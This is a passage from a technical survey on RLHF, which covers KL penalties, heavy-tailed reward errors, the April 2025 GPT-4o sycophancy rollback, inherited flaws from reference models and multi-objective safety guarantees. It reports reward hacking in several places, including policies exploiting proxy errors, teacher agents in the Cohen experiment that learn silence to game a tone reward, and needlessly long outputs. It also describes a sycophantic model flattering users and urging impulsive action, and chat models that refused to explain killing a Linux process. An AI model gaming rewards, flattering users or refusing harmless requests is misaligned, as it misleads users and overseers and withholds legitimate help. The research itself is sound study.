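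Suppose the chance that the proxy overrates a response by more than $t$ points is $1/t^3$. The baseline then gives a response overrated by more than a million points once in $10^{18}$ responses. A candidate that gives such responses once in 100,000 gains at least 10 points on average, but its KL divergence from the baseline is only about 0.0003 nats. If the chance were $e^{-t}$, which is light-tailed, the same change would require a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

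If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy this close to the baseline has almost the same true reward. Users lose almost nothing, but anyone who relies on the measured score will wrongly believe that the model has improved. The more worrying case is when the true losses are heavy-tailed because very rare responses are disastrous. By the same theorem, the average loss can then grow without limit even if the KL divergence is tiny.

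How weakening the KL penalty affects the true reward depends on the tails of both the proxy's errors and the true reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that the true reward grows without limit as the penalty weakens if the errors are independent of the true reward, both are light-tailed, and the true reward has no maximum. They think the independence assumption is probably false in practice.

They looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and a 7-billion-parameter one called Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat with Starling. The scores looked light-tailed, except that Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also used an optimisation method to search for token sequences that Starling overrated. A policy that produced the best such sequence 1% of the time would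 have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise its score by less than 0.03 points. Light-tailed scores suggest that the errors are light-tailed too, but don't prove it, and other reward models may behave differently.

A limit on $\chi^2$ removes this problem whenever the scores have a finite variance, because the average score can't rise by more than $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ standard deviations. In the example with a KL divergence of 0.0003, $\chi^2$ is about 100 million. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, prove related limits using the Rényi divergence, one version of which is $\ln(1+\chi^2)$. In their experiments, penalties of this kind did better than a KL penalty at keeping the proxy close to a better reward model. They created the heavy tails artificially, by altering the scores and by attacking the reward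 at the token level, so the experiments support the remedy but don't show how often heavy tails occur in practice. The theorems limit how much a score can be inflated but don't guarantee that the true reward rises.

### Remedies without a guarantee

In practice, a KL penalty often works despite its weak theory. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models with the best of several penalty weights. Their win rate against reference answers rose from 12.8% to 16.9% at 0.5 billion parameters, and from 26.3% to 52.8% at 3 billion. The paper proposes penalising large training gradients as an alternative to the KL penalty. The paper also found over-optimisation without a learned reward model. In a test on school mathematics, a model trained without any penalty over-optimised the reward for correct formatting at the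 expense of accuracy.

A developer can also fine-tune the reward model to give low scores to responses it might otherwise score too high, as *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) does. Training with a KL penalty worked much better than training without one when using the original reward model, but training without the penalty worked better when using the fine-tuned one. Dropping the penalty means relying on the reward model to avoid overly high scores for every kind of response that training might find.

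### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

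The candidate went through OpenAI's usual review and generally did well on offline evaluations of areas such as mathematics, coding, chat quality and personality. OpenAI then gave it to a small share of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions in real use, and those users seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could block a launch focused mainly on malicious users and high-stakes topics such as suicide. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's written rules for its models discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk.

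Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the numbers were favourable, and OpenAI launched the update. The company later called this "the wrong call".

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, adds details from current and former employees. Engineers had made many versions of the update and A/B tested the few with the best intelligence and safety scores. Users preferred responses from the winner, known internally as HH, and it made them more likely to return daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users excessively.

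Users complained soon after the launch. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

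OpenAI also said it would add sycophancy tests to its review process and treat behaviour problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch. It would also let staff block a launch on their own judgment, even when the A/B results looked good. The company planned an optional trial phase for users who wanted to give direct feedback.

### Would a certificate have stopped it?

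A certificate based on the A/B test would have approved the update. According to the employees, users did prefer HH and return to it more often, so a stricter test would have found no statistical error, and a larger trial would only have made approval more certain. Fresh prompts and a single pre-chosen candidate protect against luck in the data, so they wouldn't have helped with a score that rewards flattery.

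Replacing the reward model with new human judgments would not have helped either, because people's immediate preferences were themselves the misleading proxy. New judgments are otherwise the safest way to certify what people prefer. Measuring long-term satisfaction would be better but takes longer, and daily return visits are a poor substitute because HH did well on those too.

The correlated-proxy bound would almost certainly have blocked the update, which combined several changes to training and so very probably moved the model much further than the bound allows. It would also have blocked nearly every useful update of that size. To apply the bound, OpenAI would have needed trusted ratings of the old model's responses and an estimate of $\chi^2$ between the two versions.

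A no-worse test of sycophancy itself would have been far more practical. Suppose OpenAI had scored both models' answers to the same prompts for flattery and unjustified agreement, and accepted the candidate only if the test showed that its average was no more than $\zeta$ worse than the baseline's. If HH was worse by more than that, a test at $\delta = 0.05$ would have rejected it at least 95% of the time, even with few prompts. A larger test set would mainly have helped good updates to pass. The test would have required someone to decide in advance to measure sycophancy, and a scoring method that could detect it. The expert testers' doubts were a reason to build such a test before the launch.

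Even this test would have compared HH only with the version it replaced, known as GG. OpenAI described the restored model as more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said that the last couple of updates were sycophantic. OpenAI didn't go back further because it wanted to keep GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Requiring a certificate of no added sycophancy could have prevented HH's release, but users would still have had a sycophantic model.

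## Whether a flawed reference model passes on its flaws

Many baselines have known flaws, like the sycophantic version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored in April 2025. Whether the next model inherits them depends on how the developer uses the old one. If the old model is only the standard to beat, its flaws don't limit the new model. If training penalises moving away from the old model, the flaws become harder to fix, by an amount the developer can calculate. If training starts from the old model, its flaws can persist even without that penalty.

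### What each method presumes about the old model

| Method | What it presumes | If the presumption is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test against a minimum score | A known performance figure | The candidate has to beat the wrong number |
| Paired safety test | Only that the old model can answer the test prompts | No test is possible |
| Reweighting of logged responses | Known response probabilities, above zero wherever the candidate's are | The estimate misses some of the candidate's responses |
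| SPIBB | Known response probabilities | The new policy copies the errors in the estimated ones |
| Conformal Policy Control | An acceptable risk, and known response probabilities | The guarantee doesn't apply |
| Correlated-proxy bound and χPO | Adequate coverage of the new model's responses | The guarantee becomes too weak to be useful |

Only Conformal Policy Control presumes that the old model behaves acceptably. The other guarantees hold for a terrible baseline too.

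### Bar, anchor and starting point

An old model can have three roles in an update. As a **bar**, it sets the performance the candidate has to match. As an **anchor**, it is the reference model that training penalises the candidate for moving away from. As a **starting point**, it supplies the weights that training adjusts.

The same model often serves as the anchor, the starting point and the bar, but different models can fill these roles. In the classic recipe, the supervised fine-tuned model is the anchor and starting point, while the bar would be whatever model users have now. A developer who builds a successor from a newly pretrained model may use the old model only as a bar. The old model's flaws can still reach the successor if the developer trains it on responses the old model wrote.

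### A bar allows any repair the test can detect

A no-worse test restricts how much worse a candidate can be than the baseline but lets it improve by any amount. If the baseline gives dangerous advice on 30% of medical prompts, a candidate that gives it on none can pass, even if its responses are very different from the baseline's.

The test may not detect the repair, though. Suppose a flaw affects 1% of prompts. Fixing it adds at most 1 point to the average, and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 15,500 prompts when the two models differ as much as in the earlier examples. On a test set made only of affected prompts, the same repair adds nearly 100 points, and a few dozen prompts are enough to detect it.

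A no-worse-than-baseline guarantee also doesn't require an update to fix the baseline's flaws. A developer who knows about a flaw can require some improvement by making the margin negative. Suppose the baseline fails on 30% of the medical prompts, and the candidate fixes two thirds of these failures and adds no new ones. With about 45 prompts, the developer then has an 80% chance of certifying, at $\delta = 0.05$, that the failure rate has fallen by at least 5 percentage points.

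A repaired model fails the no-worse-than-baseline test when the scoring favours the flaw that was removed. If raters prefer flattering answers in 60% of comparisons, a repaired model that no longer flatters wins only 40% against the flattering baseline and fails. Replacing the baseline would not help, so the scoring has to change.

### How strongly an anchor resists repair

The resistance follows from the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective. For one prompt, the objective is

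$$\sum_y \pi(y)\Big[r(y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\Big]$$

where $r$ is the training reward. Lambert gives the standard derivation, which has three steps:

1. Define a new policy by multiplying each reference probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

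2. Solve this equation for the reward, which gives $r(y) = \beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + \beta \ln Z$, and substitute it into the objective. The reference model cancels, leaving $\beta \ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$.
3. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when $\pi = \pi^*$. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read this formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior belief about which response to give, and the reward is the evidence that updates it. A flaw in the reference model is then a bad prior, which enough evidence can overcome.

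To find out how much evidence, compare a good answer $g$ with a flawed answer $f$. Dividing their probabilities removes $Z$:

$$\ln\frac{\pi^*(g)}{\pi^*(f)} = \ln\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(g)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(f)} + \frac{r(g)-r(f)}{\beta}$$

If the reference gives the flawed answer 99.9% of the time and the good one otherwise, the first term on the right is −6.9. With $\beta = 0.1$, the good answer needs a reward advantage of 0.69 to appear half the time and 1.15 to appear 99% of the time. The table repeats the calculation for other references. Its last column uses the Bradley-Terry formula to convert the advantage needed for 99% into the share of comparisons in which raters prefer the good answer.

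| Reference gives the flawed answer | Advantage for even odds | Advantage for 99% good answers | Preference rate for 99% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% of the time | 0.22 | 0.68 | 66% |
| 99.9% | 0.69 | 1.15 | 76% |
| 99.9999% | 1.38 | 1.84 | 86% |

The reward advantage a good answer needs to overtake a flawed one is proportional to $\beta$, so it is five times as large at $\beta = 0.5$ as at $\beta = 0.1$. It grows only with the logarithm of the reference's odds against the good answer, so even an answer the reference gives one time in a million can become the more likely one if raters clearly prefer it. But if raters prefer the good answer only 60% of the time and the reference gives the flawed answer 99.9% of the time, the trained model at $\beta = 0.1$ still gives the flawed answer about 95% of the time.

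An anchor to the reference model penalizes a narrow repair only on the prompts it affects. Raising the probability of the good answer from 0.1% to 99% on one prompt produces a KL divergence of 6.8 nats on that prompt. If 1% of prompts have the flaw, the average over all prompts is only 0.07 nats. A chi-squared penalty is much larger for the same repair, because the chi-squared divergence on each affected prompt is about 980.

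### Copying and capping the old probabilities

SPIBB keeps the whole flaw until it has enough data. If the threshold is 10 and the baseline gives a good answer once in 1,000 tries, SPIBB needs about 10,000 logged responses to the same prompt before it can make that answer more likely, however large the answer's reward advantage.

Conformal Policy Control is more permissive, because it caps the ratio between the new and old probabilities and then rescales the result. Suppose the candidate gives the good answer 99% of the time and the flawed answer 1% of the time. A ratio limit of 10 cuts the good answer's probability to 1%, which is ten times its 0.1% under the old model. The flawed answer stays at 1%, so after rescaling each has a probability of 50%. With a limit of 1, the good answer's probability is about 9%, and with a limit of 100, it is about 91%.

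Even at a limit of 1, rescaling makes the good answer about 90 times as likely as before, because the candidate has removed most of the flawed answer's probability and the cap doesn't restore it. If the system samples from the candidate, it discards most drafts, needing about 50 per answer at a limit of 10 and about 90 at a limit of 1.

### The penalty in GRPO works differently

The log-odds formula applies only if the training software optimises the stated objective, and popular software often doesn't. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) compares ways of estimating the KL divergence from sampled tokens. An estimate can be right on average and still update the model in the wrong direction, depending on whether the software subtracts it from the reward or adds it to the training loss.

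The simple log-ratio estimate of the KL divergence gives the correct gradient when it is used in the reward. When it is used in the loss, its gradient averages to zero, so it adds noise without keeping the new model close to the reference. GRPO normally adds a less noisy estimate to the loss. Shah and colleagues show that this minimises a different quantity at each token, the forward KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, which averages over tokens drawn from the reference model instead of the new one.

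The forward penalty also has an exact solution, which Aminian, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models*, give in an equivalent form:

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{Z' - r(y)}$$

where $Z'$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. If a single token decides between the good and the flawed answer, this formula gives the result of GRPO's penalty for the earlier example:

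| Penalty, with $\beta = 0.1$ and a 99.9% flawed reference | Advantage for even odds | Advantage for 99% good answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Usual (reverse) KL | 0.69 | 1.15 |
| Forward KL, as in GRPO | 0.20 | 10 |

The forward penalty lets a good answer become common more easily but makes it hard to remove the last of the flaw. When a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, the flawed answer keeps about 10% of the probability at $\beta = 0.1$, compared with about 4% under the usual penalty. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.005 under the forward penalty reduces its share to about 0.5%. These figures assume that the software doesn't rescale the rewards, but standard GRPO does.

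Shah and colleagues also tested the choice by training Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems. At $\beta = 0.05$, the model trained with the correct version of the usual penalty outscored the one trained with GRPO's version by 6% in relative terms on mathematics tests and by 19% on science questions unlike the training problems. They didn't measure whether either version removed particular flaws.

### What the reward penalises, ignores or favours

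The log-odds formula also shows which flaws training can remove. If the reward penalises a flaw, the good answer gets a higher reward than the flawed one, and a small enough $\beta$ makes the flaw as rare as the developer wants.

If the reward doesn't depend on a flaw, the good and flawed answers score the same. The second term in the formula is then zero, and the odds of one answer against the other stay as they were in the reference model, whatever $\beta$ is. Removing the anchor doesn't change this. The flaw can still become more or less common by accident, for example if long answers score higher and the flaw appears mostly in long ones.

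If the reward shares the flaw, training makes the flaw worse. Suppose the reference model flatters users 1% of the time, and raters prefer flattery in 55% of comparisons, which corresponds to a reward advantage of 0.2. The trained model then flatters users 7% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$ and 35% of the time at $\beta = 0.05$. In this case the anchor to the reference limits flattery, so weakening it by lowering $\beta$ harms users.

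Rewards based on human judgments share the flaws of the people who make them. Korbak and colleagues cite evidence that crowd workers may be biased towards particular varieties of a language, and note that most studies recruited workers only from the United States or only from the United States and Southeast Asia.

The choice of $\beta$ therefore depends on whether the reward is more trustworthy than the reference on a given behaviour, not just on how flawed the reference is. The answer may differ between behaviours, but the same $\beta$ applies to all of them.

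### When the reference only imitates good behaviour

A reference model can have flaws that the people it learned from don't. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies a reference trained to predict what trusted people would do. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful predictor can't rule out much, so it gives some probability to actions that those people would never take. Reinforcement learning can then find these actions and make them common.

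A small KL divergence from the imitator therefore doesn't ensure a small one from the people. Suppose the trusted people never take a certain action, and the imitator takes it 1% of the time. The imitator is still close to the people by the measure used in its training, which gives a divergence of 0.01. A new policy identical to the imitator has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the people.

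The main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable pattern of behaviour and gives simpler ones more weight. The argument runs as follows:

1. Take any event that has never happened before, and a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward.
2. For each pattern the imitator considers, there is another that behaves identically until the event and then switches to the high-reward policy.
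3. Past data can't distinguish the two, so the switching pattern loses weight only for its extra length. If describing the switch takes 20 extra bits, its weight is at least $2^{-20}$ of the original's.
4. Following the switching pattern after the event therefore costs at most about $20 \ln 2$, or 14 nats, in total, however long the agent then runs.

More training data hardly helps. It leaves fewer simple events that have never happened, but the complexity of the simplest remaining one grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The result matters if the highest-reward behaviour is harmful, which Cohen and colleagues argue is plausible for very capable agents.

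No real model is an ideal imitator, so they also ran an experiment with Mixtral-8x7B, an open model that had learned only to predict text. One copy played a student. They trained another copy to play a teacher, rewarding it when a separate program judged the student's replies to be positive in tone. They limited the teacher's total KL divergence from the original Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation.

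The teachers learned to say nothing, because their silence drew more empty replies from the student, and each empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Teachers with a budget of 20 nats used much of it in the first few turns. After that, staying silent used almost none, because Mixtral predicted that the pattern would continue. These teachers also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more rewarded turns into the conversation. Teachers with 10 nats fell silent less reliably.

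GPT-3.5 Turbo judged the original model's conversations better than the 10-nat teachers' in 85% of pairs and better than the 20-nat teachers' in 89%. In longer conversations with the same total budget, empty replies were about as frequent for the 10-nat teachers and more frequent for the 20-nat ones. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence over a conversation instead of the average per token.

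They also argue that the trained teachers differ from the human data by more than 10 nats, because fewer than one in 22,000 real conversations would have a teacher who keeps saying nothing. This holds only if the trained teacher is almost always silent, since one that fell silent in half of its conversations might differ by only about 4.3 nats. The argument is weak for the 10-nat teachers, and the experiment is small, with six trained teachers and a crude reward. Still, the experiment clearly shows that a simple, repetitive flaw can use little of the allowed KL divergence even when it is very unlike the original model's normal behaviour.

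Research on robots found a reference model with the opposite fault. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, trained neural networks to imitate expert movements and used them as anchors. Away from the demonstrations, the networks should have become less certain, but they became more certain, often about poor actions. The penalty for choosing a different action depends on this certainty:

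$$\text{penalty} \approx \frac{(\text{difference between the two policies' average actions})^2}{2\,(\text{reference's standard deviation})^2}$$

For a difference of 1, the penalty is 2 when the standard deviation is 0.5 and 200 when it is 0.05. The penalty therefore pulled hardest towards the reference where the reference had the least data. Replacing the network with a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data led to much better policies on simulated walking and hand-manipulation tasks.

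Spreading a reference's probability more widely on unfamiliar prompts would reduce the overconfidence that Rudner and colleagues found but worsen the problem that Cohen and colleagues describe, where the reference gives bad answers too much probability. The same reference can have both problems on different prompts.

### Flaws that survive without an anchor

The exact solution depends on the anchor and the reward, not on where training starts, but real training also depends on the starting point because the model learns from its own samples. If the model gives the good answer once in 1,000 tries and training draws 8 responses per prompt, there is a 0.8% chance that any of the 8 is good. When all 8 earn the same reward, the model can't learn anything from comparing them.

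The common practice of filtering training problems by difficulty makes this worse. Lambert reports that developers of reasoning models often keep only the problems that the starting model solves 20 to 80% of the time, because it learns little from the others. This filter would remove every prompt on which the model fails 99.9% of the time. The solution is to train the model directly on good answers, usually through supervised fine-tuning.

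Lambert also says that models that have already had extensive post-training can be much harder to change. One example is excessive refusal, as when some chat models in 2023 refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process because of the violent word. Lambert says it is often best to change this kind of behaviour by starting again from the pretrained model.

Several studies find that biases from pretraining persist through later training. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) fine-tuned different pretrained models on swapped instruction datasets and measured their cognitive biases. The biases clustered much more strongly by pretrained model than by instruction dataset. Instruction tuning normally doesn't use a KL penalty to keep the model close to a reference, so such a penalty probably isn't why the biases persisted.

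*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) examined the internals of three model families, OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2. Post-training changed the strength of stereotypes only modestly and left them in the same parts of the network. Copying internal activations from the pretrained model into the post-trained one, or vice versa, affected the stereotypes about as much as copying them within one model. Gender bias was the strongest both before and after post-training, followed by bias about professions and then race.

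*Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) followed Olmo-3-7B, an open model with public checkpoints, through four stages of training. The pretrained model's bias score was 17.8%, of which the paper classes 9.8 points as deep. Deep bias stayed close to that level through preference training and reinforcement learning, while shallow bias grew at every stage.

Covert prejudice about dialects also seems hard to change. *Aligning to What?* (2025) trained models from the Llama 3 and Mistral families with several methods and datasets, including comparisons written entirely in African American English. None meaningfully changed the models' covert biases, and supervised fine-tuning beforehand appeared to make those biases harder to change. The reward may not have reflected this flaw, because comparing two texts in a dialect doesn't necessarily penalise prejudice against its speakers.

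Other evidence shows that post-training can change biases substantially. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) reviews work in which instruction-tuned models favoured female and Black job applicants but penalised those with disabilities, while the base models showed much weaker effects. The result also depends on how bias is measured. Tuned models often show less explicit bias when a prompt states someone's group, but implicit bias can remain. A developer who tests only with direct questions could conclude that a flaw is gone when the model has only learned to answer those questions without showing it.

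These studies show that flaws persist, but they can't separate the effect of the starting point from that of a reward that favors neither biased nor unbiased answers. Separating the two would require rewarding the unbiased answer directly and varying the starting model and the anchor independently.

### Why developers anchor anyway

Without any penalty, the best policy for a given reward puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response. Korbak and colleagues point out that this would be undesirable even with a perfect reward, because a model that always gives the same story or phrasing loses the variety that users want. Its probabilities also no longer show how uncertain it is.

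An anchor also helps a model keep skills that the new reward doesn't measure. Lambert describes a study by Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) that compared many fine-tuned models. KL divergence from the starting model explained 96% of the variation in how much the models forgot of their earlier tasks. The study measured this divergence on prompts for the new task, so a developer can estimate forgetting without testing every old skill.

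However, KL divergence treats skills and flaws alike, so staying close to the reference model preserves both. The result that supports anchoring also suggests that flaws the reward doesn't cover will remain.

Reinforcement learning tends to stay close to the starting model even without a penalty, because it learns from responses the model already gives. Lambert cites a navigation experiment by Chu and colleagues (2025) in which training used directions such as "north" and the test used "left" and "right". Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the test from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning on fixed examples cut it to 1.3%.

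This may be one reason some developers can do without the KL penalty. According to Lambert, the penalty is still the most common safeguard in training on human feedback as of 2026, but many teams that train reasoning models have removed it, including those behind Magistral, Open-Reasoner-Zero and Skywork OR-1. Their rewards come mostly from automatic checks, which are harder to exploit than a learned reward model, and their training runs are long enough for the penalty to hold the model back.

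The experiments by Shah and colleagues only partly support this. When the model learned from its own current responses, a smaller $\beta$ led to higher mathematics scores. When the responses came from weights several updates old, training without a penalty became unstable, and a $\beta$ of only 0.005 stabilized it.

### Testing the remedies

Lowering $\beta$ is the simplest way to let a model move away from a flawed reference. This helps correct flaws the reward penalises, has no effect on flaws the reward doesn't measure, and makes flaws the reward favours grow faster.

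Resetting the reference means periodically replacing the anchor with the current model. Each reset lets the log-odds move by another $(r(g)-r(f))/\beta$. If the reward stays the same and training reaches the exact solution each time, $k$ rounds are equivalent to one round with $\beta$ divided by $k$. Resetting therefore weakens the penalty gradually, which helps in practice because the model samples more good answers in each round and the developer can check for damage between rounds. Shah and colleagues cite a finding that regular resets can close the performance gap between training with and without a penalty.

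He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, use a compromise, in which the anchor is a mixture of the initial model $\pi_0$ and the current one $\pi_t$:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{\alpha}\,\pi_t(y)^{1-\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 1$ the anchor is fixed, and with $\alpha = 0$ it resets at every step. The log-odds formula shows what this does to a flaw. If $L_t$ is the log-odds of the good answer after round $t$ and $\Delta$ is its reward advantage, exact training would give

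$$L_{t+1} = \alpha L_0 + (1-\alpha)L_t + \frac{\Delta}{\beta}, \qquad \text{which tends to} \qquad L_0 + \frac{\Delta}{\alpha\beta}$$

In the long run, the mixture therefore acts like a fixed anchor with $\beta$ multiplied by $\alpha$. The paper's experiments include $\beta = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.1$. With these values and an advantage of 0.1, if the reference gives the flawed answer 99.9% of the time, the probability of the good answer would be only 0.7% after the first round, but about 50% after four rounds and nearly 100% eventually.

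He and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B on summarising, helpfulness and harmlessness, using a larger model to provide the reward and GPT-4 Turbo as the final judge. The table shows how often each method's best checkpoint beat the initial model.

| Method | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 83.0% | 86.9% | 85.5% | 85.2% |
| Mixed anchor | 98.3% | 93.2% | 85.8% | 92.4% |

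Most of the gain is in summarising, and the difference in harmlessness is too small to mean much. The method also replaces reinforcement learning with a weighted form of supervised fine-tuning, so the anchor may not account for the whole gain. In a cleaner comparison, which changed only the penalty in PPO and kept its clipping, the win rate over the initial model on helpfulness rose from 80.9% to 90.4%.

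Dropping the initial model from the mixture led to reward hacking. Responses became needlessly long, and 8% never reached an end marker. A small pull towards the initial model prevented this, but none of these experiments tracked a specific flaw in that model.

A developer can also anchor to several models at once. Aminian and colleagues prove that penalising a weighted sum of KL divergences is equivalent to using one reference whose log-odds are the weighted average of the original references' log-odds. Suppose one reference gives the good answer 0.1% of the time and another gives it 90% of the time. With equal weights, the combined reference gives it about 9% of the time. At $\beta = 0.1$, the advantage needed for the good answer to reach even odds is then 0.24, compared with 0.69 under the first reference alone.

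If any reference in the combination gives a response zero probability, so does the trained model. A single reference can therefore rule out a dangerous answer, but it can also rule out the repair. With forward KL, the combined reference is an ordinary average of the probabilities, which gives about 45% good answers in this example, and no single model can rule out a response. The paper is purely theoretical and doesn't test either version.

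Cohen and colleagues propose a reference model that assigns each action the lowest probability it gets from any plausible model of the trusted people. Suppose one plausible model assigns 90% to a careful answer, 10% to a blunt one and 0% to silence, and another assigns them 85%, 5% and 10%. The new reference assigns 85%, 5% and 0%. The remaining 10% is the probability that the system asks a person for help. If one of the plausible models matches the trusted people's true behaviour, limiting KL divergence from this reference is at least as strict as applying the same limit to divergence from the people themselves.

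Nobody knows how to compute such a reference for a real language model. Training several models and taking the minimum might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic. The method also can't remove the trusted people's own flaws.

The table applies the log-odds formula to the main remedies, with a reward advantage of 0.2 in each case. In the middle column, the good answer has the higher reward, and the original reference gives the flawed answer 99.9% of the time. In the last column, the flawed answer has the higher reward, and the original reference gives it 1% of the time. The better reference lowers these rates to 10% and 0.1%.

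| Training setup | Flawed answers when the reward penalises the flaw | Flawed answers when the reward shares it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original reference, $\beta = 0.1$ | 99.3% | 6.9% |
| Weaker penalty, $\beta = 0.01$ | Under 0.001% | Over 99.9% |
| Four rounds with resets, $\beta = 0.1$ | 25% | 97% |
| Original and better reference, equal weights | 59% | 2.3% |
| Better reference alone | 1.5% | 0.7% |

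Only a better reference model helps in both columns. A developer can make one by fine-tuning on corrected examples before reinforcement learning begins. This also makes good answers common enough for the model to learn from them. The developer has to know about the flaw and have people who can write the corrections.

If a program can recognise the flaw reliably, the developer can also filter out flawed responses when the model is in use. Korbak and colleagues describe this as another kind of Bayesian update, which sets the probability of unacceptable responses to zero and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. Filtering takes little extra computation if the flaw appears in 1% of responses, but if it appears in 99.9%, the system would need to generate about 1,000 drafts per answer.

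The remaining option is to train without the anchor and use the old model only as the bar that the new one has to meet in testing. The anchor then can't prevent training from correcting the old model's flaws, and the test protects users from losses that the anchor would have prevented. The test has to use a different score from the training reward and cover every skill the developer wants to keep, since nothing in training now protects the skills it leaves out. More candidates will probably fail, so a model with a known flaw may stay in use while the developer trains another.

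A reasonable approach to a known flaw would combine a corrected reference, a weak penalty and a test that requires improvement on the flaw itself. This approach can't target a flaw that nobody has noticed. If such a flaw happens not to affect the reward, the new model will probably keep it, and the new model will pass a no-worse test because the old one had the same flaw.

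## Who can be made worse when the average improves

Suppose an update improves a model's answers by 2 points on a 100-point scale for 95% of prompts and makes them 20 points worse for the other 5%. The average rises by 0.9 points. With a margin of zero and the noise assumed in earlier examples, a paired test on about 19,000 prompts has an 80% chance of correctly certifying that the update is no worse than the baseline on average.

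About 950 of the 19,000 test prompts would come from the affected 5%, and their average loss would be about 12 standard errors from zero. The developer already has this evidence but will see it only if those prompts are identified as a group.

### Stronger guarantees

Let $\Delta(x)$ be the candidate's average score over its possible responses to prompt $x$, minus the baseline's average over its own. The table lists four guarantees that go beyond one overall average.

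| What must be no worse | Condition | Can finite data certify it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Several objectives | $J_k(\pi_{\mathrm{new}}) \ge J_k(\pi_0) - \zeta_k$ for every score $k$ | Yes |
| Each named group of prompts | $\mathbb{E}[\Delta(x) \mid x \in g] \ge -\zeta_g$ for every group $g$ | Yes, with enough prompts from each group |
| All but a small share of prompts | $\Pr\big(\Delta(x) < -\tau\big) \le \alpha$ | Yes, if $\Delta(x)$ can be measured prompt by prompt |
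| Every prompt | $\Delta(x) \ge -\tau$ for every $x$ | Not without further assumptions |

The update in the example would pass a group test unless someone had named the affected group. It would also meet the share condition at $\alpha = 0.05$, which limits the share of prompts that get worse but not how much worse they get.

Testing alone cannot guarantee that an updated model does no worse on every prompt, because any untested prompt could be an exception. If the model does no worse on any of 10,000 random prompts, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that it does worse on at most 0.03% of prompts. For a service with 10 million requests a day, that could still mean up to 3,000 worse answers a day.

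### Several objectives at once

*Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) extends SPIBB to problems with several rewards. The user weights the rewards, and the algorithm maximises their weighted sum. In every situation, it also requires the new policy to do at least as well as the baseline on each reward separately, according to the model estimated from the data. A poor choice of weights can then miss a possible improvement, but it shouldn't make one objective worse to improve another.

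SPIBB needs very little extra data to handle more objectives, because the number of objectives appears only inside a logarithm that is already large. In the earlier example with 25 situations, going from one objective to 20 would add at most about 12% to the visits needed.

The theorem covers every objective in every situation, so it gives the strongest kind of guarantee in the table. It relies on a finite list of situations and, like the soft version of SPIBB, allows a loss of up to $\epsilon V/(1-\gamma)$. The experiments used $\gamma = 0.99$ and budgets $\epsilon$ from 0.01 to 1. Even the smallest budget allows a loss of $V$, half the largest possible loss, so the evidence for safety at these settings is again experimental.

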